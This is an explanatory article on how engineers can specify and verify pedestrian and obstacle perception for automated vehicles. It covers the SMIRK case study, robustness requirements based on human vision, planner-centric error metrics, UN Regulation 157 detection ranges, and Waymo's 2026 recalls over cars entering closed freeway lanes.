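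The developers first applied this check to the whole image. That worked fairly well for nightfall or heavy fog, which are ODD exits, but so many pixels showed road and sky that the check could not distinguish a pedestrian from a cone. The version they kept examines only the detected figure, so it is better at rejecting cones but less suited to detecting nightfall. The developers also switched it off for objects closer than 10 m, where its results were unreliable.

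The check rejected every geometric shape in the tests, but it also added 2,762 misses, all within 50 m. Misses of the construction worker rose from 54 to 2,600, which was most of the increase, while misses of the businesswoman rose only from 74 to 87. The worker belongs to the ODD, but he was absent from the training images and probably looks less like them than the businesswoman does. Input can therefore be out of distribution and still inside the ODD. SMIRK must reject false detections that do not resemble the training data but still recognise a worker who does not resemble it.

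A design decision makes these misses worse. Once SMIRK has rejected an object, it keeps rejecting it in all later images. One wrong rejection can therefore cause a long run of misses, which probably explains much of the result for the five-image rule. Borg and colleagues marked this rule as unrelated to the data requirements, but including a construction worker in the training data might well have helped SMIRK meet it.

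After a rejection, SMIRK leaves the braking to the driver. A driverless car has nobody to take over, so it would have to brake for unfamiliar objects, as a factory truck does. SMIRK could do the same if its ODD contained no object except one pedestrian, because anything the radar detected ahead would be that pedestrian and the car would not need a camera to decide whether to brake. The developers need the neural networks only because they also expect boxes and cones on the road, which their ODD definition excludes.

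### What would violate "all situations"

Besides the numerical limits, the specification contains broader requirements. The perception function must perform as required "in all situations Ego may encounter within the defined ODD", where Ego is the car. It must also identify pedestrians within 50 m "irrespective of their appearance". It is hard to establish when the function has violated either requirement.

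A single missed pedestrian violates neither, because the specification permits a 7 per cent miss rate. Engineers therefore have to decide which images to average over. The construction worker illustrates the difference:

| Possible meaning of "irrespective of their appearance" | Result of the complete system | Violation? |
|---|---|---|
| The average miss rate for all figures is at most 7 per cent | 3.2 per cent | No |
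| The miss rate for each figure is at most 7 per cent | About 9 per cent for the construction worker | Yes |
| The miss rate doesn't depend on the figure | 2,600 misses for the worker, 87 for the businesswoman | Yes |

The 9 per cent is an estimate that assumes each of the three pedestrian figures appears in a third of the images taken within 50 m. Borg and colleagues checked one figure separately, the child, whom they expected to be the most difficult case, and found a miss rate of only 0.8 per cent.

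The phrase "all situations" raises the same problem. If a pedestrian entering the picture counts as a situation, the complete system missed 22 per cent of the pedestrians in that situation. If each of the 1,848 scenarios in the final test counts as one, an eighth miss among a scenario's roughly 110 images of the pedestrian would violate the requirement. Borg and colleagues instead report results for nine groups, such as running pedestrians and children.

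On a real road, "irrespective of their appearance" would have no limit. Someone might wear a cardboard box as a costume, and no camera could distinguish them from a box. Engineers could, for example, restrict the requirement to people whom a human would recognise in the same image. They would also have to decide whether a pedestrian with a pram or a dog is still inside an ODD that permits no other objects.

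Borg and colleagues require SMIRK to detect pedestrians only in upright poses and explicitly exclude people who are sitting or lying on the road. In a factory, the scanner must detect a cylinder on the floor to cover this case. The exclusion simplifies the training data, but a walker may still faint or fall. It is in the requirements and not in the ODD. The car is therefore still within its ODD when someone is lying in the lane, and there is no ODD exit to trigger a warning to the driver.

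### When a second pedestrian is allowed

Borg and colleagues suggest using SMIRK to study what happens when developers extend an ODD. If the only change is to allow a second pedestrian, each of the two can follow any of the 4,928 scenarios, which gives 4,928², or about 24 million, ordered pairs. If order doesn't matter, there are about 12 million. At 11 seconds per scenario, the original set contains about 15 hours of video, while video of the ordered pairs would run for more than eight years. Combining the ordered pairs with four kinds of weather and five levels of light would give almost 490 million combinations.

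Developers wouldn't need to record all of them. In most pairs, the two people are far enough apart in the image that one hardly affects the detection of the other. A pair is difficult when one person hides the other or the network detects both as a single person. Engineers can calculate from the geometry when two figures overlap, but not which overlaps will cause detection errors.

The specification would also need changes. One data requirement permits only one pedestrian per image. With more than one, SMIRK would have to track which person is which to apply the five-image rule. The permanent rejection of an object also relies on there being only one object. Without reliable tracking, the car could reject a cone and then ignore a child who walks past it.

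In his dissertation, defended in December 2025, Feifel argues that safe pedestrian detection needs a structured safety argument based on verifiable evidence, and proposes a methodology for building one. *PCICF* (Gu, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues, 2025), presented at a conference in April 2026, extends SMIRK's images to scenes with several pedestrians. It provides no new safety case or new limits for an emergency brake. Gu and colleagues call it impossible to specify all combinations of pedestrians, and chose 104 crossing patterns instead of millions of pairs.

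In these patterns, up to three people cross from each side. Four groups are possible, which gives eight patterns when people come from only one side. When they come from both, the 16 combinations of groups and six possible delays between them give 96 more, for a total of 104. Each person's size and speed are fixed. Gu and colleagues reached this total by leaving out some differences, without showing that those differences don't matter.

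They use the patterns as a catalogue that software can use to classify crossings in real videos. For a single person crossing, the software found the right pattern in 85 per cent of the videos from left to right and 80 per cent from right to left. Many of the errors involved people far away. In one video, the software mistook a picture of a person on the side of a tram for a second pedestrian coming from the other side.

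## Requirements based on what people can see

Nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels, so a phrase such as SMIRK's "irrespective of their appearance" is hard to check. Researchers have therefore looked for requirements that engineers can check. Some describe the class only partially, for example by setting a maximum height. Others use human eyesight as the standard, or count only the errors that change how the vehicle drives.

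### Why an airbag is easier to specify

*Challenges in applying the ISO 26262 for driver assistance systems* (Spanfelner, Richter and colleagues, 2012) compares systems that recognise objects with an airbag. Airbag engineers treat an accident as an acceleration above some threshold. A court case showed that this rule is too simple. A pothole produced the same acceleration, the airbag opened and the car had an accident. But the rule gives an answer for every acceleration, so engineers can work out in advance where it will be wrong.

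No such rule exists for recognising objects. Spanfelner and colleagues consider it impossible to describe all objects and their classes, so developers have only recorded samples as a partial specification. Samples can mislead, just as a straight line may fit a few measurements from a sine curve well but be wrong almost everywhere else. Ordinary software tests don't help much either, because engineers can show that every artificial neuron calculates correctly without learning whether the network will find an obstacle.

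Rick Salay and Krzysztof Czarnecki's *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* asks what the specification for recognising a pedestrian would be. It cites evidence that rules only partly capture human categories and that people also need examples. It estimates that without a specification, about half of the verification and testing methods in ISO 26262 no longer apply, even if engineers can read and understand the program.

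### Rules that cover part of the class

Salay and Czarnecki therefore ask developers to write the strongest partial specification they can. A partial specification is a rule that every correct answer must satisfy but that doesn't determine the answer by itself. For example, a pedestrian is almost certainly less than 8 feet (2.4 m) tall. This condition is necessary but not sufficient, since most things below that height are not pedestrians. Something standing upright with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head is very probably a pedestrian. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, because a wheelchair user doesn't meet it.

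The height rule can remove false detections. In the camera from the earlier examples, a 2.4 m object at 40 m is about 120 pixels tall. If the function reports a pedestrian at that distance who is 160 pixels tall, the figure would be 3.2 m tall and is probably on a billboard. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017), an earlier version of the argument, suggested a limit of 9 feet (about 2.7 m), which accepts more false detections from billboards but rejects fewer unusually tall pedestrians, such as someone on stilts.

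The 8-foot rule also depends on the distance estimate. Suppose a 1.7 m pedestrian is 40 m away, but the function estimates 60 m. The person is 85 pixels tall in the image, which would mean a height of 2.55 m at 60 m, so the rule would delete a real pedestrian. Rules about position carry a similar risk. Salay and Czarnecki suggest that a pedestrian can't be in a shop window, because a figure there may be a mannequin, but a person waiting in a glass bus shelter can look much like a figure in a window.

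A necessary condition can only rule out pedestrians the function has reported, so it can't reveal those the function has missed, and a miss is usually the more dangerous error. A sufficient condition could reveal misses, because anything that meets it should be in the object list. But to apply it, a computer has to find legs and a torso in the image, and these have no definition in pixels either. Salay and Czarnecki call this the grounding problem. They suggest describing the body with a wire-frame model that a computer can fit to an image, but developers still have to train part of that model on examples.

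Another kind of rule compares the perception function's answers for two images, so an engineer can check it without defining a pedestrian. For example, if everything in an image moves one pixel to the right, a pedestrian should still count as a pedestrian. In symbols, F(g(x)) = F(x), where x is the image, g is the change and F is the perception function. The same rule could cover snow or darkness, but it needs a limit on the amount of change, because with enough snow nobody could recognise the pedestrian.

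### How much frost people can see through

In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) base this limit on human judgement. Under their rule, if a change to an image doesn't affect people's judgement, it shouldn't affect the machine's either.

They first needed a common scale for different changes. The setting of an image filter is a poor scale, because brightening a dark picture makes objects easier to see, while brightening a bright one makes them harder to see. Hu and colleagues instead use visual information fidelity (VIF), an existing measure that estimates how much of the original picture's quality remains. It equals 1 if nothing has been lost. They define the visual change as

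Δv = 1 − VIF

and set it to zero if people can't see the change or if it improves the picture. In their examples, a brightness change on a picture of a car gives a Δv of 0.507, and a strong blur gives 0.985.

The requirements fall into two classes. Correctness-preservation requires the function to be right at least as often on changed images as on the originals, as long as Δv stays below a limit. Engineers need labelled images to check this. Prediction-preservation requires the function to give the same answer on a changed image as on the original at least as often as it does when the change is tiny. Engineers can check this on unlabelled images because it only compares the function's answers with each other.

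For frost, the limits are 0.84 and 0.91. Hu and colleagues checked them on ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, which had to decide whether a picture contained a car:

| Requirement for frost | Range | Target | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness-preservation | Δv up to 0.84 | 99.57 per cent correct, as without frost | 99.07 per cent |
| Prediction-preservation | Δv up to 0.91 | 99.20 per cent of answers kept, as with a tiny change | 99.11 per cent |

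The first shortfall means that errors more than double, from 43 to 93 in 10,000 images, although it looks small. Between 0.84 and 0.91, only the rule on keeping answers applies.

### The experiment with 2,000 people

To choose realistic changes, Hu and colleagues went through a checklist of 1,470 ways machine vision can go wrong and kept 954 that a change to a single image could represent. They selected eight changes: frost, brightness, contrast, blur, noise, image compression and two kinds of colour shift.

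About 2,000 people took part through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, and chose between "car" and "not car". Each kind of change had 1,000 pairs of original and changed pictures. Five people judged every picture, for 80,000 answers in total, and nobody saw two versions of the same picture. Hu and colleagues sorted the pairs by how much the picture had visibly changed and looked for the point at which people's answers became significantly worse than on the originals.

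That point differed greatly between changes. For blur, accuracy held up to a Δv of 0.98, but for one of the colour shifts only up to 0.48. The limits also depend on the camera. When Hu and colleagues repeated the experiment with much coarser pictures, the limit for frost fell from 0.84 to 0.61. Setting limits for a pedestrian only 19 pixels tall would therefore need a separate experiment. Written limits can also be ambiguous. For brightness, the paper's text gives 0.80 and 0.86, but its table gives 0.87 for both.

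Hu and colleagues then checked 13 trained networks, and none met the requirements with 95 per cent confidence. They attribute this to the training, which didn't cover the full range that people tolerate. But the check is also very hard to pass. For ResNet50 and noise, the average shortfall in accuracy was 0.45 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.61. With that much uncertainty, the network would have had to be a full point more accurate on noisy pictures than on clean ones to pass. It was right on 99.5 per cent of the clean ones, so even a perfect score on the noisy ones would probably have failed. A larger test would have helped. The size of each shortfall is more informative than whether the network passed, and several networks came close to their target for keeping their answers unchanged or slightly exceeded it.

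The comparison with existing benchmarks is more convincing. Those benchmarks apply each change at five fixed strengths, and many of their pictures show only mild changes. For frost, blur and noise, the main benchmark stops short of the strongest changes people can tolerate. One network ranked second of seven for accuracy on compressed images, both in the benchmark and under correctness-preservation, but last for giving the same answer before and after compression. It kept 93.7 per cent of its answers, against a target of 99.9 per cent, and accuracy alone did not reveal this shortfall.

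### What a comparison with people leaves out

Both requirements compare a function with itself. A function that finds only 60 per cent of pedestrians in clear images satisfies correctness-preservation if it also finds 60 per cent in frost. Developers still have to set a limit on the miss rate, such as the one in a thousand used earlier, and they can't get that limit from the experiment.

The rule covers single images, so it leaves out movement, which often reveals a pedestrian at dusk. It also covers only one artificial change at a time. People may tolerate moderate frost and moderate darkness separately but not together, and nobody measured the combination. The changes include frost, blur and noise, but not partial obstruction, such as a van hiding half of a pedestrian.

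Human errors become part of the requirement. If people stop recognising a dark coat on an unlit road, the function is also allowed to fail from that point on, even though a thermal camera or a lidar could still detect the person. The 200-millisecond viewing limit makes the standard more lenient still, because a driver who can watch a figure for two seconds will probably recognise it through more frost than someone who only glimpses it. Hu and colleagues limited the time partly to make the comparison between people and machines fair, but road safety depends on what an attentive driver can see.

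The limits are also hard to connect to an operational design domain (ODD). An ODD might exclude fog below a certain visual range, but no weather instrument measures Δv. The vehicle can't calculate Δv while driving either, because it would need the same image without the fog. So a developer can use a limit of 0.84 in the laboratory, but not directly to detect when the vehicle has left its ODD.

Above all, the rule treats every object alike. A missed pedestrian in the vehicle's lane counts as much as one on the far pavement.

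### Counting the errors that change the plan

Philion and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, weigh perception errors by their effect on driving. They give planning software the real objects in a scene and record the probability it assigns to each future position of the vehicle. Then they give it the detected objects and measure how much the probabilities change. Their measure, PKL, adds up these changes over the next few seconds. *Object criticality for safer navigation* (2024) gives this period as four seconds and notes that a perfect detector scores zero.

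The difference at one moment is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If p is the probability of a position given the real objects and q the probability given the detected ones, it is the sum of p·ln(p/q) over all positions. The following illustrative example has only two outcomes, braking or driving on:

| Missed pedestrian | Chance of braking with real objects | Chance of braking with detected objects | Divergence |
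|---|---|---|---|
| In the lane, 20 m ahead | 90 per cent | 10 per cent | 1.76 |
| On the far pavement | 10 per cent | 8 per cent | 0.0025 |

For the pedestrian in the lane, the sum is 0.9·ln 9 + 0.1·ln(1/9), or 1.76. An ordinary miss rate counts one miss in each row, but by this measure the miss in the lane is about 700 times as serious.

Small errors can also have large effects. *A Step Towards Efficient Evaluation of Complex Perception Tasks in Simulation* (2021) shows a simulated car that stopped because one corner of a wrongly reported object lay in its lane. A difference of a few centimetres can determine whether the car stops, but it hardly changes a score based on how well the reported box overlaps the real one.

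A perception error can be serious even if it barely changes the vehicle's plan. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) gives an example with non-existent objects close to the vehicle's path. The vehicle behaves almost as before, so PKL is only −0.248 in the paper's notation. The paper's own measure, based on how the planning software rates its options, is −61.654. The two scales aren't comparable, but according to the paper, the false objects drastically changed these ratings even though the chosen path stayed nearly the same. On a slightly narrower road, the vehicle might have braked.

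These measures depend on the planning software. If that software ignores cyclists, failing to detect one doesn't affect the score. When developers change the software, they have to measure every detector again. A developer can use PKL to decide which of two detectors is better, but a specification also needs a maximum acceptable value and a reason for choosing it.

The correctness-preservation rule works with any suitable measure of performance, so developers could combine the two approaches by replacing accuracy with PKL. The rule would then require that frost within the range people tolerate not make the plan worse.

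### Driving models without an object list

All of this assumes a perception function that reports objects. Many newer systems are end-to-end models, which developers train as a whole to produce a path or steering commands from sensor data. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that the term covers very different designs. UniAD still detects and tracks objects internally, but learns to do so in a way that serves planning. World4Drive describes the scene in numbers that have no assigned meaning and learns without labelled objects.

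Guan and colleagues argue that the important question is whether such internal descriptions help the model plan safely, not whether they exist. For someone writing a specification, it matters a great deal whether they exist. If a model outputs only a path, the requirements discussed so far fare as follows:

| Requirement | Can engineers check it? |
|---|---|
| Report a pedestrian at 35 m | No, only whether the vehicle brakes in time |
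| Report no pedestrian taller than 8 feet | No, because the model reports no pedestrians |
| Keep the same answer in frost that people tolerate | Yes, by comparing the paths with and without frost |
| Keep PKL below a limit | No, because the calculation starts from detected objects |

Testing the whole vehicle takes more effort and reveals less about the cause of a failure. If the vehicle doesn't brake for a pedestrian, engineers can't easily tell whether the model failed to recognise the person or predicted that the person would stop. A common shortcut is to compare the planned path with the one a human driver took in a recording. Guan and colleagues consider this limited evidence of safety. A vehicle that passes an obstacle on the left scores badly if the driver passed it on the right, although both paths may be safe.

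Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, show that engineers can check at least one requirement without an object list, namely that a car must stay in its lane in fog, at night and in low sun, however severe these conditions are. Their networks only steer a simulated car, which travels at a constant 32 km/h. The lane leaves 67 cm on each side of the car. They calculate that a steering error of 0.84 degrees uses up this margin in 1.85 seconds, so they allow no larger lasting error.

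For each of many places along the road, the method blends a clear picture with one in full fog. The blend is x(s) = clear + s·(fog − clear), where s runs from 0 to 1. The method then calculates a range of steering commands for all values of s at once. For example, if an artificial neuron calculates 3s − 1 and replaces negative results with zero, its output must lie between 0 and 2. Repeating this through every layer gives a range for the steering that may be wider than necessary but includes every command these blends could produce.

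On a simulated highway, the calculation matched the driving tests in all six cases that involved fog, night or low sun. On a city road with tighter bends, it matched in four of six. In the other two, a network drove safely in fog and at night but failed the calculation, because Ghalan and colleagues also allow the fog to vary from place to place.

Ghalan and colleagues also tested a network trained only on clear images. On the city road, its average steering error was 69 per cent of the permitted value in full fog, but 101 per cent at a fog strength of 0.41. The network would therefore have passed a check done only in full fog. Ghalan and colleagues say this result explains why the car left its lane on every lap. However, the car drove those laps in full fog, where the calculated error was within the limit. The average over the whole road may have hidden a large error in one bend. They have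 not yet tested the car at intermediate fog strengths.

This requirement has the same weakness as those of Hu and colleagues, because it also compares a network with its own output on clear images. A blend of two pictures also may not look like thinner fog. The method needs small networks, because the calculation takes more computation as networks grow. The largest network here had about 100,000 artificial neurons. A model that handles all of city driving would be much larger and would have to meet other requirements besides staying in the lane.

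Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, keeps an object list for this reason. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model that developers can train end to end but that still outputs objects, their attributes and parts of the road network, so that other software can check its results during the drive. A separate layer verifies each planned path. In August 2026, the company's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) called this layer non-negotiable and said it applies physical limits and traffic law. On the same day, Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) quoted Waymo's head of onboard software on the risks of competitors' single end-to-end systems. Waymo has a commercial interest in that argument, and neither of its posts gives numerical limits for the layer.

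The idea resembles Salay and Czarnecki's safety envelope, in which conventional software runs alongside the learned function and enforces a simpler requirement that engineers can specify completely, such as avoiding any object, whatever it is. The factory truck's scanner works this way. Waymo describes its own layer as AI-based, so engineers can't easily tell what it will do in every case. They can specify a speed limit or a minimum distance exactly, but the layer can enforce the distance only if something has detected the other road user.

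## Motorway driving: detection distances set by law, and closed lanes

Motorways have a kind of access control, because pedestrians and cyclists may not use them, but cars there drive more than 20 times as fast as the parking car at Stuttgart airport. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets some of the limits that developers would otherwise have to choose themselves. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake without help from the driver, and specifies in metres how far ahead their sensors must reach.

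### Permitted roads and speeds

The driver may switch the system on only where pedestrians and cyclists are banned and a physical barrier divides the two directions of traffic. The driver also has to stay in the seat, belted and ready to take over. When the system can't handle a situation, it issues a transition demand, a request for the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the car begins to stop by itself, normally no earlier than ten seconds after the request, braking at no more than about 4 m/s².

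The original version, which came into force in January 2021, allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, as GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* records. In September 2020, Germany had proposed raising the limit to 130 km/h, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs. The higher limit came into force on 4 January 2023. Above 60 km/h, the car must be able to change lanes by itself when the driver doesn't respond, for example to reach the hard shoulder.

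Shakeri's short example of a motorway domain left open whether someone walking along the motorway is inside the ODD. Under the UN regulation, this person is inside it. The ban on pedestrians is a property of the road, but a car travelling at up to 60 km/h must still avoid an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses its lane at up to 5 km/h.

This requires the perception function to detect people beside the lane and estimate where they are heading. With a delay of 0.5 s and a deceleration of 5 m/s², a car needs 36 m to stop from 60 km/h, a distance it would cover in 2.2 s without braking. A pedestrian who will reach the middle of the lane in 2.2 s is still 3 m from the middle, outside a lane 3.5 m wide. Above 60 km/h, the regulation requires only strategies that reduce the potential for a collision.

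### Checking the required detection range

The carmaker declares a maximum speed and a forward detection range. The range must be at least the value in the regulation's table, which assumes a deceleration of 5 m/s². In the following extract, the last two columns apply the stopping-distance formula to those values:

| Maximum speed | Required range | Braking distance at 5 m/s² | Time left for the delay |
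|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 46 m | 28 m | 1.1 s |
| 80 km/h | 60 m | 49 m | 0.5 s |
| 100 km/h | 90 m | 77 m | 0.5 s |
| 120 km/h | 130 m | 111 m | 0.6 s |
| 130 km/h | 150 m | 130 m | 0.5 s |

Above 60 km/h, the legal distances are therefore close to the formula's result for a delay of about half a second, and they leave almost no reserve. At 130 km/h, a car braking at 4 m/s², the value used earlier for a car, needs 181 m to stop. If it first detected a stationary lorry 150 m ahead, it would hit the lorry at about 57 km/h.

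Under the regulation, if a slippery road prevents the car from braking at 5 m/s², the system must lower its maximum speed to match its actual detection range and braking capability. On a road where the car can brake at only 2.5 m/s², a range of 150 m permits about 94 km/h. In fog that reduces the range to 75 m on a dry road, the car may drive at up to 90 km/h. To make these adjustments, the system must also estimate grip and visibility while driving.

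Visibility is hard to measure from the sensor's own output. If a sensor detects nothing beyond 75 m, the road may be empty or there may be fog. The regulation requires continuous self-checks and gives the example of confirming that the system has detected an object at the declared range at least once since the car started. That check shows that the sensor works but can't reveal fog half an hour later, so the carmaker also has to describe how the system detects conditions that shorten its range.

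The regulation defines detection range as the distance at which the system can "reliably recognise a target", but it doesn't specify a miss rate for "reliably". Testers check the declared distance on a track. A few successful track runs can't show that the miss rate is low, so the authorities also have to rely on the carmaker's documents and test drives on public roads.

### When a lorry pulls into the lane

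No detection range helps if another vehicle moves into the lane just ahead of the car. The regulation therefore has a separate rule for cut-ins, which uses the same mechanics with the closing speed in place of the car's own speed. If the car closes in at a speed v and brakes at a after a delay t, it needs a gap of v·t + v²/(2a) to avoid a collision. Dividing by v gives the shortest time to collision at which braking is still sufficient:

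TTC = t + v/(2a)

The regulation sets t at 0.35 s and a at 6 m/s², which is harder braking than it assumes for the detection range. The car must avoid a collision if the time to collision is longer than this value at the moment when the other vehicle's front tyre is 30 cm past the lane marking. These are the resulting limits for three closing speeds:

| Closing speed | Shortest time to collision | Gap |
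|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 0.8 s | 4.5 m |
| 50 km/h | 1.5 s | 21 m |
| 80 km/h | 2.2 s | 49 m |

Suppose the car is travelling at 130 km/h and a lorry at 80 km/h pulls out in front of it. If the gap is 22 m, the car must avoid the collision. The rule doesn't apply at 19 m, where the car would hit the lorry at a speed difference of about 17 km/h with the same delay and braking.

The rule also applies only if the lorry keeps its speed, so it does not cover a driver who pulls out and then brakes. In addition, the lorry's sideways movement must have been visible for at least 0.72 s before the tyre reaches the 30 cm line. If the lorry drifts sideways at 1 m/s, the movement has to be visible from when the tyre is 42 cm short of the marking. At that moment the lorry is about 32 m ahead, and the function has to distinguish the start of a lane change from wandering within the lane.

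Engineers can test this rule completely on a track because it specifies only speeds, distances and times, not the lorry's appearance. The perception function still has to recognise the lorry and the lane marking, but the rule specifies exactly which physical situation it must handle, unlike SMIRK's "irrespective of their appearance".

If the gap is shorter than the formula specifies, the system still may not switch itself off, and it must reduce the risk at least as well as a competent and careful human driver could. A general clause also requires it to avoid any collision that it can safely avoid. For these shorter gaps, a comparison with human drivers therefore replaces the formula's precise obligation. That comparison concerns the outcome of a manoeuvre, whereas Hu and colleagues compared answers about single pictures, but both require someone to decide what a good human driver could have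 done.

### Debris and the ten-second handover

At any speed it is allowed to drive, a car must also stop for a stationary vehicle, a stationary road user or a blocked lane. The main text of the regulation does not define how large an object must be to block a lane. Most debris falls between a mattress, which presumably blocks a lane, and a plastic bag, which presumably doesn't.

The choice of size matters at motorway speed. In the camera used earlier, a car 1.5 m high is 20 pixels tall at 150 m, while a piece of lorry tyre 20 cm high is less than 3 pixels tall. The tyre reaches 20 pixels only when it is 20 m away, a distance the automated car covers in about half a second at 130 km/h. If the developers instead require the car to brake for anything 3 pixels tall, it will probably brake needlessly for shadows, patches of tar and metal joints in bridges, with fast traffic behind it.

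Another vehicle may also hide the debris. Suppose the car follows at 130 km/h with a gap of 65 m, and the vehicle in front swerves around a fallen ladder at the last moment. To stop within 65 m after a delay of 0.5 s, the car would have to brake at almost 14 m/s², which ordinary tyres can't deliver even on dry asphalt. Even with a better perception function, it would have to steer around the ladder, hit it or keep a longer gap from the start.

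The regulation's examples of unplanned events include roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings and a load falling from a lorry. The system must issue a transition demand as soon as it detects such an event. But a car at 130 km/h reaches debris 150 m ahead in 4.2 s, well before the driver's ten seconds to take over have passed, so the system has to handle the debris without the driver.

For a planned event, such as a motorway exit, the system must issue the demand early enough for the car to stop before the event even if the driver never reacts. At 130 km/h, a car covers 361 m in ten seconds and needs another 163 m to brake at 4 m/s², so the demand must come at least 524 m ahead. A map can give that much notice, but a sensor would have to recognise the limit of the operating domain at more than three times the distance required for an obstacle.

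The UN forum for vehicle regulations had set a target of mid-2026 for a regulation on automated driving systems that would cover more than lane keeping.

### Thirteen cars in freeway work zones

Waymo's driverless taxis, which have nobody to hand control to, drove on motorways until problems with how they handled cones and closure signs led to two recalls in five months. Waymo describes the first recall in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator.

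On 11 April 2026, one Waymo car in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into a planned work zone on a freeway. Five more entries followed on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it introduced measures to help its cars identify closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, and on 8 June its safety board decided on a recall. The recall covered all 3,871 vehicles with the fifth-generation system that could drive on freeways without a driver.

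The measures taken in April evidently didn't prevent the May entries, which involved a different cue. The Phoenix cars had missed signs at ramps, while the Bay Area cars drove through a row of cones.

Waymo says the software failed to recognise the work zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. It does not say in the filing how many of the seven Bay Area entries each cause explains. Where the priority was wrong, the car may have detected every cone correctly. A row of cones is mostly empty space, so software that only avoids touching objects can drive through a gap. Stopping for anything in its path, as the factory truck does, would not have helped, because there was nothing in the gap.

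Twelve of the 13 entries happened on two days. Cars that run the same software will tend to make the same mistake at the same closure, so a fleet's errors can cluster like SMIRK's misses in consecutive images. Unlike individual human drivers, a fleet has an operator who can block a road for all its cars after the first one has gone wrong. It is not clear from the filing how quickly Waymo could do this. The filing also doesn't give the number of closures the cars handled correctly, so nobody can calculate a miss rate from the 13 entries.

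Waymo had not finished a remedy when it reported the recall in June, and NHTSA's 17 June version of the report describes only the general aim. According to the July version, the new software recognises work zones better, gives them more priority over other hazards, and slows the car when it detects that it may be in one. Waymo also improved its information about planned closures and gave its remote staff more ways to assist a car that has entered a work zone. It began returning cars to freeways on 25 June, and all its driverless cars had the new software by 29 June.

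Slowing down is useful even if the car detects its mistake late. With the delay and braking values used earlier for a car, stopping takes 121 m from 105 km/h but only 21 m from 40 km/h.

### Eleven more entries and a ban

The problem continued after the remedy. Citing the recall documents, Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo cars were involved in eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November 2026, and three more on 9 November. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in these incidents, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. On 19 November, Waymo filed a recall over the closed-lane incidents, covering 4,488 fifth- and sixth-generation vehicles, apparently its whole fleet. It filed another recall the same day about hand signals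 from police officers.

By then, California's Department of Motor Vehicles had banned the cars from the state's freeways. A spokesperson quoted by Rivers called Waymo's driverless freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety" because its cars kept entering active construction zones with workers, vehicles and equipment. According to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*, the department described three entries in Burlingame and an attempt to get around a highway patrol car during a traffic break, in which police use a moving patrol car to hold back all the lanes. The Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked it.

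Waymo then stopped all its freeway driving in the United States. It had allowed its cars on freeways in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). At the time of the recall, Waymo was still working on a software remedy.

Entries into a closed lane matter even without a collision, because the usual assumptions of motorway driving no longer hold there. Behind the cones there may be people on foot, stationary machinery, vehicles travelling the wrong way and no valid lane markings. The perception function must handle all of these conditions at once and at motorway speed, although normal motorway driving does not require it to.

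The count alone isn't enough to judge whether the June software was an improvement, because Waymo may have driven many more freeway kilometres in the autumn than in the spring, or met more closures. But regulators can conclude that 24 entries in seven months are too many without establishing a trend, particularly when each one may bring a car close to workers who rely on the cones.

### When a restriction needs its own sensor

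Developers can remove work zones from an ODD by adding two words to a document. The car, however, doesn't stay out of a work zone because the document excludes it. To avoid an ODD exit, it has to recognise the edge of the domain before crossing it. Each restriction of this kind therefore adds a requirement to the perception function, unless the car can get the information from somewhere else:

| Restriction | How the car can recognise the limit |
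|---|---|
| At most 130 km/h | From its own speed sensors |
| No freeways | From its position on a map |
| No heavy rain | From weather reports, or from a rain sensor once it is already raining on the car |
| No closed lanes | From closure schedules, or by detecting signs, cones and patrol cars |
| No people in the lane | By detecting people |

The last restriction saves no work, as with the second pedestrian in SMIRK's specification. Excluding closed lanes saves only some. Recognising a closure from outside is probably easier than driving safely among workers, but the developers now have to specify every form a closure can take. The two recalls and the California ban involved at least three: signs at a ramp, a row of cones, and a patrol car without cones.

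The United Nations regulation also contains this hidden requirement. The system must recognise "all situations" in which it needs to return control to the driver, and the carmaker declares which types of situation these are. If the carmaker leaves roadworks with temporary yellow markings off its list, the car can comply with the list and still fail to ask the driver to take over at such roadworks. The word "all" causes the same difficulty here as in SMIRK's specification.

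The six Phoenix entries involved planned closures, so a schedule from the road authority could have kept the cars away without any sensor. But contractors start late, move cones and leave signs standing after the work is finished, and no schedule includes a traffic break. A car that relies on the schedule also needs a rule for when the schedule doesn't match what its sensors detect. The safer rule is to treat the lane as closed if either source indicates a closure, although this causes some needless detours.

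Waymo banned its cars from freeways altogether, which ruled out a great many safe kilometres to avoid a small number of closed lanes. Because a lane can close within minutes but freeway locations change slowly, a car can check the wider restriction against a map, which makes it easier to obey than a ban on closed lanes alone.

Waymo had narrowed its domain in this way before. After a car drove onto a flooded road, it added weather-related limits and updated its maps as an interim remedy, and all the affected cars had the update by 20 April 2026, according to an NHTSA letter. Narrowing the domain is quick because the network does not need retraining, but it also moves some of the risk elsewhere. Passengers who would have taken the freeway may now ride through city streets, where the car drives more slowly but meets cyclists, crossings and children.

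### Testing AI models as ODD sensors

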